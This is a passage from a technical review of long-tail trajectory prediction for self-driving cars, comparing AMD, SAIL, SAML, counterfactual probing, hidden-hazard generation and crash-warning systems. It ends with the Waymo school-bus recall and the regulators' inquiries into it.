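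The combined scores have their heaviest tail on Waymo's data and are lowest on Argoverse 2, with nuPlan in between. Navarro and colleagues link this to Waymo's denser vehicle traffic. However, they recalibrate the thresholds and weights to the feature distributions of the dataset in use. If they did this separately for each of the three datasets, a score of 5 on nuPlan would not mean the same as a 5 on Waymo's data, and comparing how dangerous the datasets are would require one fixed set of thresholds.

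## Does training with all three measures improve prediction?

AMD uses prediction error, collision risk and kinematic complexity only to pick test cases. SAIL, its successor, also trains with them. Comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much training with the measures helps, although SAIL changes other parts of the training too. SAIL predicts slightly better on the hardest few per cent of trajectories and shows no clear gain elsewhere.

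### How SAIL uses the scores

Rao and colleagues feed the three scores of each training trajectory to a small network, which gives each of four possible alterations a probability and a strength. SAIL then applies the most probable alteration to the observed part of the trajectory.

| Alteration | Effect on the observed history | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify | Drops points that lie close to a straight line between others | Bring out the shape of a sharp turn or swerve |
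| Shift | Moves the whole history by one random offset | Create variants of a rare manoeuvre |
| Mask | Sets randomly chosen positions to zero | Imitate occlusion or sensor failure |
| Subset | Keeps one continuous stretch | Imitate a road user who comes into view late |

Rao and colleagues expect the network to choose "simplify" when the complexity score is high and "shift" when the risk score is high, but they do not report which alterations it chooses. On nuScenes there is little to simplify, since a two-second history has only five positions.

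SAIL uses the altered copies only for contrastive learning, as in FEND. It pulls together the internal representations of a trajectory and its altered copy and pushes away those of other trajectories. After ten epochs, it sorts trajectories into five clusters with K-means and does the same for trajectories in the same cluster.

SAIL also has to predict the three scores from the history and the map. Training adds the squared errors of these predictions to the ordinary forecasting loss:

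(ŷ_e − y_e)² + (ŷ_r − y_r)² + (ŷ_s − y_s)²

The hats mark the network's estimates of error, risk and complexity. To estimate a high risk score, for example, the network has to detect a car approaching from the side, which should also help it forecast that the target will brake. Once trained, the model takes only the history and the map as input, so it can run in a car, where the true scores aren't available yet.

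The three scores have different units, which may distort this loss. Suppose a trajectory has a complexity of 12 and an inverse TTC of 0.5, and the network's predictions of both are off by 10%. The complexity term is then 1.44, which is 576 times the risk term of 0.0025. Rao and colleagues don't mention rescaling the scores, so the loss may mostly reward predicting jerk.

AMD has the same four alterations, but Rao and colleagues apply them at random, and the network does not predict any scores.

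### Results two seconds ahead

The main comparison uses two-second predictions on nuScenes and defines the tail by the reference model's error. The table gives minFDE in metres. CSD is a 2025 predictor with specialised decoders for clusters of trajectories.

| Model | Top 1% | Top 2% | Top 3% | Top 4% | Top 5% | Other 95% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEND | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
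| CSD | 2.22 | 1.69 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.18 | not given | 0.30 |
| AMD | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| SAIL | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

SAIL's headline result is a 28.8% lower error than CSD on the hardest 1% of trajectories. But Rao and colleagues leave AMD out of SAIL's results table, and SAIL's improvement over AMD on the same 1% is 5%. AMD has the lower error on the top 4% and 5%. If both papers rank the same trajectories, the averages imply that those between the top 3% and the top 5% have a mean error of 0.65 m with AMD and 0.77 m with SAIL. SAIL still has the lower average error along the path in every column, for example 0.56 m against AMD's 0.64 m on the top 5%.

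Results on the ETH/UCY pedestrian data are similar. SAIL's minFDE on the top 1% is 1.69 m, compared with 1.75 m for AMD. AMD's is 1 or 2 cm lower on the top 4% and 5%, and both average 0.27 m overall.

SAIL does slightly worse than some rivals on ordinary trajectories, but the gaps of two or three centimetres hardly matter for driving. On the other 95% of nuScenes, its minADE is 0.16 m, against 0.14 m for FEND, and its minFDE is 0.19 m, against 0.16 m for AMD. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the loss in minADE and attribute it to the training's focus on rare cases.

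SAIL's lead over older methods may partly come from mismatched settings. SAIL's table lists TrACT's errors as 2.65 m on the top 1% and 0.31 m overall, and presents them as two-second results. Zhang and colleagues published those figures for TrACT with 20 paths and a three-second horizon. SAIL predicts 25 paths, and its minFDE over all trajectories is 0.23 m at two seconds but 0.34 m at three. If both papers describe their settings correctly, SAIL has no lead over TrACT on average. Whether it leads on the top 1% is then unknown, because Rao and colleagues report results for that subset only at two seconds.

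### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a model, retrain it and see how much worse it gets. The table gives the minFDE of SAIL's variants on nuScenes, again at two seconds.

| Variant of SAIL | Top 1% | Other 95% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 1.58 m | 0.19 m | 0.23 m |
| No loss for predicting the scores | 2.10 m | 0.24 m | 0.28 m |
| Random alterations instead of guided ones | 1.88 m | 0.23 m | 0.27 m |
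| No contrastive loss on altered copies | 1.83 m | 0.22 m | 0.26 m |
| No contrastive loss on clusters | 1.80 m | 0.22 m | 0.26 m |
| Clusters fixed after the first ten epochs | 1.72 m | 0.21 m | 0.25 m |

The best evidence that the scores help is that removing either of the two parts that use them harms prediction more than removing any other part. The error on the hardest 1% rises by 33% without score prediction, and by 19% when the alterations are random instead of guided by the scores.

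SAIL's experiments do not show that three scores help more than one, because no variant uses a single score or a pair. Prediction error alone might account for the whole gain. The test tail consists of the trajectories on which the reference model did worst, and SAIL learns to predict that same error. GALTraj also made large gains on the tail using prediction error alone. Eight training runs, one for each combination of the scores including none, would show what each contributes. A further run with the scores shuffled among trajectories would show whether any extra prediction task has a similar effect.

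AMD has neither guided alterations nor score prediction, yet its error on the top 1% is 1.66 m, lower than that of SAIL with either part removed. Without the scores, SAIL may do worse than AMD because Rao and colleagues tuned the rest of SAIL with the scores in place. The ablation suggests that score prediction lowers the error on the top 1% by 0.52 m, but the full SAIL model's error is only 0.08 m lower than AMD's.

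Ordinary tuning choices change the results about as much as the scores do. With four clusters instead of five, SAIL's error on the top 1% is 1.70 m, and with two it is 1.95 m. For AMD, a different schedule for updating one of its encoders raises the error from 1.66 m to 2.04 m, and lowering only the first contrastive loss's weight from 1.0 to 0.5 raises it to 2.00 m. In both papers, the figures for the best setting are identical to the headline results, so the team appears to have chosen the settings on the same cases it used for the final comparison. Choosing them this way favours the complete model over its rivals and its own ablated variants.

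Neither paper reports how much the results vary between training runs. Two teams' results for the same base predictor were far apart, so the variation could be large.

### Each model on its own worst cases

Two seconds is a short horizon for judging safety. Sun and colleagues found that errors over five seconds match human judgements of added danger better than errors over three seconds. Many failures become visible only after the car has committed to a manoeuvre, such as entering a junction or the wrong lane.

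For both SAIL and SAML, Rao and colleagues therefore ran a second test on nuScenes, with a six-second horizon and five predicted paths. They ranked the test trajectories by each model's own error and averaged the error over the worst 1% to 5%. The rows for the four outside models are identical in the two papers, so one table of minFDE₅ can combine both papers' results.

| Model | Own worst 1% | Own worst 5% | All |
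|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 21.92 m | 12.44 m | 2.52 m |
| MTR | 21.69 m | 13.37 m | 2.61 m |
| LAformer | 19.03 m | 11.61 m | 2.42 m |
| Q-EANet | 18.78 m | 11.49 m | 2.45 m |
| AMD | 18.47 m | 11.36 m | 2.39 m |
| SAIL | 17.21 m | 10.72 m | 2.42 m |
| SAML | 14.72 m | 9.41 m | 2.34 m |
| SAML, half the training data | 19.33 m | 11.52 m | 2.56 m |

This test compares models more fairly because no single model's failures determine which cases count. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (Thuremella, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the 10% of cases MTR predicted worst, MTR's final error was 20.85 m, while two other predictors, AutoBot and Wayformer, had errors of 13.91 m and 13.77 m. On each predictor's own worst 10%, AutoBot's error was 23.91 m and Wayformer's was 21.72 m. A test built on MTR's failures would therefore have ranked MTR last, although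 MTR had the smallest error of the three on its own worst 10%.

The drawback is that the models are no longer compared on the same cases. Thuremella and colleagues found that only 15–18% of the cases in each model's worst 10% were also in the worst 10% for both other models. SAIL's lower figure therefore means that its worst errors are smaller than AMD's, but not necessarily that it does well on the scenes where AMD failed.

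SAIL's error on its worst 1% of trajectories is 7% lower than AMD's, but its average error over all trajectories is slightly higher. SAML does best, with an error 20% below AMD's, and uses its own Tail Index instead of SAIL's three scores.

SAML's row contains at least one wrong number. Its average final error is 11.50 m for the worst 3%, 10.07 m for the worst 4% and 9.41 m for the worst 5%. These figures imply that the fourth per cent averages 4 × 10.07 − 3 × 11.50 = 5.8 m and the fifth 5 × 9.41 − 4 × 10.07 = 6.8 m, but in a list sorted from worst to best, the fifth can't be worse than the fourth. Rao and colleagues write that they ranked by average error in the text and by final error in the caption, but this doesn't explain the problem, because the average errors have it too. The final errors in the other rows are consistent. The 14.72 m may still be right, but the row needs checking before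 anyone relies on SAML's lead.

SAML's ablation also suggests that the measures matter less than another part of the model, a mechanism that corrects its preference for common patterns. Removing this mechanism caused the largest loss, raising the final error on the worst 1% by 30.5%, to about 19.2 m. Removing the part that computes the Tail Index did less damage. SAML stores a prototype, or typical example, of each category of motion and estimates how strongly a new trajectory belongs to each category. If the trajectory resembles none of the prototypes, the mechanism shifts weight towards the rare categories. For example, if the network at first assigns 90% of the weight to common categories, then with plausible settings a poor match to every prototype would cut that to 28%, while a good match would leave it at 87%.

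### Why the errors stay so large

A final error of 14.7 m is more than three car lengths, and it is the error of the best of five paths. Misjudging a car's acceleration slightly is enough to produce it. A constant error of 1 m/s², about the strength of gentle braking, puts the forecast off by 2 m after two seconds and 18 m after six. The longer forecast alone would explain most of the gap between SAIL's 1.58 m in the first test and its 17.21 m in the second. The second test also allows fewer paths and picks the cases on which SAIL did worst.

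Training cannot remove all of this error, because some of it comes from signals and hidden obstacles that the model knows nothing about.

The errors are larger still without the lenient best-of-five scoring. Thuremella and colleagues score only each model's most likely path, which gives final errors over all trajectories of 6.45 m for SAIL, 6.99 m for AMD and 6.33 m for SAML. Rao and colleagues do not report worst-case results for the most likely path.

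Thuremella and colleagues also reduced large errors with a much simpler method. They averaged the most likely paths of AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR, weighted by each model's confidence, without retraining the models. This lowered the error by about 10% compared with the best single model, with gains throughout the worst 10%. But averaging can produce a path that lies between two real options and fits neither.

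### Replication and closed-loop driving

No group outside the Macau-led team appears to have retrained AMD, SAIL or SAML and published the results. Thuremella and colleagues independently tested other models in a similar way, on each model's own worst cases. Replication would be particularly useful because the AMD and SAIL papers contain the same table of manoeuvre results and reach different conclusions about how hard risky trajectories are to predict.

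None of the three models has a published closed-loop test either. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with other predictors in *Closing the Loop*. It used 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan in which the automated car and another road user would reach a shared point on their paths within three seconds of each other. One planner used only the most likely forecast. The other prepared a separate plan for each possible future and delayed choosing between them.

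| Predictor | minFDE₆ on familiar datasets | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Collisions, multi-plan planner | Driving score, multi-plan planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true future | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 14% | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR with 86% fewer parameters | 1.40 m | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |

The multi-plan planner drove best with the least accurate of these learned predictors. The collision rates are too coarse to rank the models, since 2% is one scene out of 50. The single-forecast planner still had six collisions when given perfect forecasts. Some of these collisions may come from the simulation, in which the other road users replay their recorded paths and cannot react.

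The multi-plan planner drove about equally well until the average forecast error in a scene exceeded roughly 1.3 m. AMD, SAIL and SAML have average errors of 7.50 m, 6.84 m and 6.21 m, each on its own worst 1% of cases. This suggests that a planner might do badly with all three, though the comparison is loose because the 1.3 m figure is for whole scenes and the other errors are for single trajectories. Da and colleagues also found that smaller prediction errors do not reliably go with better driving.

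Two recent studies report closed-loop results for training methods, but neither selects data by the three measures. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a model in a simulation where other road users react to it. This cut collision rates on nuScenes by up to 27.0% compared with ordinary training on recordings. *OpenLongTail* (2026) defines the long tail by type of scenario. It adds recorded and synthetic long-tail scenes to a driving model's training data and tests the model in simulation at complex junctions and work zones, and around cyclists and uncommon vehicles. As a control, it uses 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories as the extra training data. The same control would show whether selecting by error, risk and complexity works better than simply adding more data.

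## Which dangers does none of the three measures see?

A trajectory can score low on prediction error, collision risk and kinematic complexity and still have been dangerous. Sometimes a road user reacted so early that the recording looks uneventful. In other cases the recording lacks the information that would reveal the danger, such as a pedestrian behind a van, a deer, an icy road or a traffic rule.

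### Danger that an early reaction removed

Suppose a driver at 15 m/s approaches a stationary queue of cars and starts braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², when the last car's centre is 83 m ahead. The car stops ten seconds later with 8 m between the two centres. Its inverse TTC never exceeds 0.31 per second, about a ninth of the score that two cars can get when they pass safely in neighbouring lanes. The jerk is small, the car does not turn, and a model that receives the queue and the first second of braking can forecast the rest fairly well. If the driver had been looking at a phone and had not braked, the car would have hit the queue after 5.2 s, with an inverse TTC of 3.3 per second at impact.

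Counterfactual probing is meant to detect this kind of danger. It replaces a person's recorded path with one in which that person does not react, then scores the scene again. *SafeShift*, posted in 2023 and published in 2024, applied this method to about 170,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset.

The method first scores each recorded scene much as the toolkit by Navarro and colleagues does, but without caps. A road user's score is the total for its own motion plus the totals for every pair it belongs to.

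Next, the method uses a road user's history to infer which lanes it is following, then moves it along their centre line at its latest speed. A road user without a lane, such as a pedestrian in a car park, continues in a straight line. The method scores this altered path against the recorded paths of everyone else and gives the road user the higher of its two scores.

Altering one road user at a time matters because altering two together can hide a danger. Suppose a car brakes for a red light and the car behind it brakes too. If both ignored the light, the gap between them would stay the same and the pair would look safe, but if only the rear car kept its speed, it would hit the front one.

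The team then combined these scores into one score per scene. They trained and validated two predictors, MTR and an older recurrent network called A-VRNN, on the lowest-scoring 80% of scenes and tested them on the top 20%, about 35,000 scenes. The table gives the average number of road users that a predicted path collides with when everyone else follows their recorded path. Each cell gives the validation figure first, then the test figure.

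| How the team split the scenes | Recorded paths | MTR | A-VRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.057 → 0.058 |
| By clusters of lane shape and scene layout | 0.009 → 0.007 | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.062 → 0.049 |
| By safety score, highest 20% as test | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.042 → 0.099 |

Both predictors' paths hit other road users more than twice as often on the high-scoring scenes as on the validation scenes. MTR's minFDE was 1.59 m on both sets, so comparing displacement errors would not have shown the difference.

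Part of the increase comes from how the team built the split, because removing the highest-scoring scenes also makes the validation set safer than average. Compared with the random split's test scenes, MTR's collision rate rises by 64%, from 0.061 to 0.100, instead of 127%. The recorded paths are also counted as colliding more than three times as often in the high-scoring scenes. Overlapping paths raise the score, so a recording in which two paths overlap, perhaps through a small position error, is more likely to end up in the test set.

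Most of the increase in MTR's collision rate occurs without the altered paths. When the team scored only the recorded scenes, the rate rose by 115%, from 0.041 to 0.088, compared with 127% with probing. Two variants that extrapolated both members of each pair at once produced smaller increases than using no altered paths, 104% and 111%. Probing therefore found somewhat harder scenes, but the gain is small, and the team reports no repeated training runs that would show whether it exceeds chance.

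The scores also contributed little to training on their own. The team weighted each road user's training loss by its score and gave the model the score of the altered path as an extra input. This slightly raised MTR's collision rate on the test scenes, to 0.103. A separate loss term that rewards the model for giving high confidence to paths that hit nobody lowered the rate to 0.093, and combining the two lowered it to 0.086. However, the combination also worsened minFDE, which was 1.91 m instead of 1.59 m.

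### From one dataset to three

Navarro and colleagues' toolkit also includes probing. It alters the recording car and scores it against every other road user, then alters each other road user and scores it against the recording car. It keeps the alteration that raises the interaction score most, provided the increase passes a threshold. To save computation, it skips pairs that do not include the recording car, so it does not examine a near-miss between two other cars.

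The strongest alteration concerned the recording car in 34.4% of Waymo's scenes, 28.3% of Argoverse 2's and 19.7% of nuPlan's. It concerned another road user in a further 36–40% of scenes in each dataset. In total, probing marked at least 70% of Waymo's scenes and at least 55% of nuPlan's as potentially critical. A filter that selects more than half of a dataset cannot define a long tail by itself, so the scenes also have to be ranked by the size of the increase.

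The increase varies widely between datasets. Many Waymo scenes score far above their original interaction score. Argoverse 2 shows a similar pattern with less spread, and nuPlan's scores barely change. In one example, the altered path raises a pair's score by 10.5, while whole recorded scenes rarely score above 5.

Navarro and colleagues again point to Waymo's denser vehicle traffic, because a car that fails to react can only hit another vehicle if one is within reach. They also kept each dataset's own recording length (9.1 s for Waymo, 11 s for Argoverse 2 and 6 s for nuPlan), which may matter too. The driver who ignored the queue took 5.2 s to hit it, so a nuPlan scene could end before the same mistake led to a collision.

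### How plausible is a driver who does nothing?

A driver who holds a constant speed for a whole scene ignores everything for five seconds or more, but people usually look away from the road for much less time. Every car that stops for a red light or a queue would collide if its driver never braked, which probably explains why probing marks so many ordinary scenes.

One could instead calculate how long the driver could have waited to react and still avoided the crash. In the queue example, emergency braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 14 m, so the driver could have ignored the queue for 4.3 s. With a gap of 22 m between the bumpers, the margin would have been half a second. Constant-speed probing ends in a crash at 15 m/s in both cases, so it treats them almost alike. A probe with a fixed delay of, say, one second before braking would distinguish the two cases.

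The other road users also cannot respond, because they replay their recorded paths. A real pedestrian might step back from a car that fails to slow down. The car's extrapolated path can be unrealistic too. The toolkit extrapolates at constant velocity, and its description mentions no lane-following step like the one in *SafeShift*. Without one, a car at 10 m/s on a bend with a radius of 50 m would be about 8 m off its lane after three seconds, and may "hit" a parked car that even an inattentive driver would not have reached.

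Constant-speed probing also misses the motorway tailgater. Both cars already hold their speed, so setting either one to constant speed changes nothing. A probe would have to make the car in front brake hard to expose the danger.

### Hidden road users

Probing can only change the paths of road users who appear in the recording. If a child stays hidden behind a parked van throughout the recording, changing those paths cannot produce a collision with the child.

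A hidden hazard affects the three measures only if somebody reacts to it. In the failure cases that Rao and colleagues report for SAIL, the prediction errors are large because drivers stopped for hidden obstacles or signals the model could not take into account. If a driver fails to notice such an obstacle and avoids a collision by luck, the car drives on as predicted and the scene scores low on all three measures.

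In *OnCue* (November 2026), Ma, Song and colleagues insert hidden hazards into real recordings. They first define a reference car that follows the recorded route and responds to the recorded traffic, but not to the inserted road user. They choose a point where the two should meet and a "reaction window", the time between the hazard coming into view and contact. From these, they calculate the point where the reference car could first detect the hazard. They then place the pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle out of sight and use a neural network to generate a realistic path through the detection and meeting points.

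Whether a driver can stop in time depends on the length of the window. At 10 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop, so the window must be at least 1.6 s. If it is only one second, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes can slow it.

In 90.1–96.6% of the valid paths, depending on the kind of road user, both events happened within 0.2 s of the requested times. The recordings contain hardly any such encounters. Replaying the recorded road users in 33,648 Waymo logs gave three qualifying conflicts, while generation gave 13,572 tests with vehicles alone. To qualify, a road user has to approach unseen and then touch the reference car, so the count of three includes only near-certain crashes and leaves out other worrying blind corners.

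For each encounter, Ma and colleagues searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that avoids the collision. They label the test "reactive" if a manoeuvre works after the hazard appears, and "anticipatory" if one works only for a car that could have detected the hazard earlier, through the obstacle. A careful driver handles an anticipatory case by slowing down before the hazard appears. The table shows how simple driving rules did on 61 anticipatory tests with pedestrians. The last column gives the typical distance the car covers in four seconds with no pedestrian present, so a lower number means slower driving.

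| Driving rule | Collisions, pedestrian hidden | Collisions, obstacles transparent | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to visible traffic | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Same, but drive slower | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Same, but assume hidden hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |

The 100% figure follows almost from the definition, because in these tests it is too late to react once the pedestrian appears. The second row is more informative, showing that driving at about 6 m/s instead of 10 m/s prevented most of the collisions. But if the pedestrian stays behind the van, the fast and slow cars follow equally smooth paths, and none of the three scores favours the slow one.

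A collision rate measured with a single window can also mislead. For the planner PDM-Closed, lengthening the window from one second to three cut the collision rate with cyclists from 59.1% to 5.5%. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often with the longer window. In 29 situations it avoided the cyclist with the one-second window but hit the cyclist with the three-second window, apparently because with the shorter window it had already driven past the crossing point.

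Training on generated encounters made LatentDriver less likely to hit the target. After extra training on recordings alone, it hit the target in 78.4% of 484 reactive tests. When safe manoeuvres from the search made up half of the extra training data, it did so in 23.7%. The model trained on this mixture also drove more slowly, covering 58.4 m rather than 71.1 m in eight seconds without a hazard, and it touched other road users in 4.6% of tests rather than 0.4%. On the tests where it drove at least as far as the comparison model, its collision rate still fell from 77.1% to 42.0%, so slower driving explains only part of the improvement.

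As with probing, the recorded traffic in the generated scenes cannot make way for an inserted road user. In a comparison of vehicle generators, 45.7% of the inserted vehicles overlapped another road user at some point. When Ma and colleagues excluded tests with such overlaps, the trends for pedestrians and cyclists remained. Their method shows how a planner copes with a hidden hazard, but does not estimate how often a hazard is hidden behind a given van.

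### Animals, weather and fixed objects

Trajectory data usually cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Navarro and colleagues, for example, put everything else into a category called "other" and left it out of their analysis. SAIL's risk score accounts only for other road users, so a car heading for a concrete barrier on an empty road gets a score of zero.

Weather changes how dangerous a given motion is. If a car closes on another at 10 m/s from 20 m away, the TTC is 2 s in any weather, and the driver has to brake at 2.5 m/s². Braking that hard is comfortable on dry asphalt but close to the limit on packed snow.

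Cameras record much of what the tracks leave out. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) present BADAS-2.0, a system from the dashcam company Nexar that estimates from video whether the filming car is about to crash. To test it, they assembled 888 nine-second clips in ten groups, and people checked every clip. The table shows the share of events each version warned of in advance, and the average warning time of the newer version. The paper does not list the number of events per group, so the second column gives the smallest numbers that fit its percentages.

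| Group | Events | Warned in advance, BADAS-1.0 | Warned in advance, BADAS-2.0 | Average warning, BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 109 | 66.1% | 78.9% | 0.84 s |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 68.8% | 90.6% | 1.47 s |
| Cyclists | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.16 s |
| Pedestrians | 79 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 1.32 s |
| Rain | 37 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 1.53 s |
| Motorcyclists | 25 | 92.0% | 96.0% | 1.41 s |
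| Intersections | 54 | 94.4% | 96.3% | 1.76 s |
| Passing and overtaking | 30 | 96.7% | 100% | 1.47 s |
| Snow | 25 | 92.0% | 100% | 1.30 s |
| Fog | 14 | 100% | 100% | 1.34 s |
| All | 435 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 1.31 s |

The older system most often missed animals and infrastructure, which also fall outside ordinary trajectory data. More data fixed most of the problem with infrastructure. Animals remain the hardest group, and Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute part of the gap to animals that enter the road very suddenly. Even a successful warning may come too late. A car at 20 m/s travels 17 m in 0.84 s but needs 25 m to stop at 8 m/s², even if the brakes engage at once.

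The small groups support only rough conclusions, since one missed event in fog would lower that group's figure by seven points. The selection of clips is also biased. The team found many of them by running BADAS-1.0 over millions of unlabelled drives and reviewing those it rated as risky, so dangers that BADAS-1.0 did not recognise were less likely to enter the collection. For the rare groups, Nexar also searched by scene type, weather and detected objects, which reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

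### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. Children may be about to cross, and the bus can hide them. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo's report of the defect to the US road safety regulator, dates the first known case to 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph (2.2 m/s) for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school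 bus as blocking the bus, and move the car off.

Waymo corrected the software between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The report lists 12 citations and no collisions, and it notes that the cars' sensors could still detect people during these passes.

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the software fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed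 the bus, and nobody crashed. The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the filing that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The fix therefore did not end the problem. The count is weaker evidence on whether the fix reduced the problem, because only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, compared with almost a year afterwards. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

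Human drivers illegally pass school buses far more often in absolute numbers. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, cites local reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of these violations in one school year, the vast majority by people. Comparing how likely each group is to pass a bus would require mileage for both.

In the January case, three lane widths separated the car's path from the bus's, or 10.5 m if each lane was 3.5 m wide. If the car passed at 5 m/s, its inverse TTC peaked at 5 / (2 × 10.5), or 0.24 per second, a twelfth of the score for two cars that meet on an ordinary two-lane road. A gentle start in a straight line produces little jerk and almost no yaw rate. Once the car is rolling, a forecast that extends its motion along the lane is accurate. Only the moment of moving off is hard to predict, so the error score depends on whether the six-second window includes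 it.

A driver who obeys the law may well have a higher prediction error than one who drives past. Suppose a car approaches the bus at 10 m/s, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and waits. It stops after 20 m, but a model without information about the stop arm may predict that it will drive on and cover 60 m in six seconds. With a single predicted path, the final error is then 40 m. Ranking by error would therefore put the car that stopped near the top of the list and the car that drove past somewhere in the middle.

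Constant-speed probing also misses this case, because the passing car already moves steadily and the recording contains no child for it to hit. A rule check would find it, but needs data on whether the lights were flashing and the arm was out, which position tracks don't include. Navarro and colleagues list probes based on traffic rules as future work. People who review camera footage can recognise such a scene, as they did when selecting special vehicles for Waymo's WOD-E2E.

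One could estimate how dangerous a particular pass was by inserting a child who steps out from in front of the bus, as OnCue does with pedestrians behind other vehicles. The danger would depend heavily on the car's speed. Once the brakes engage, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 1.6 m from 5 m/s, but needs about 15 m from 35 mph, the speed limit on that street in Austin.
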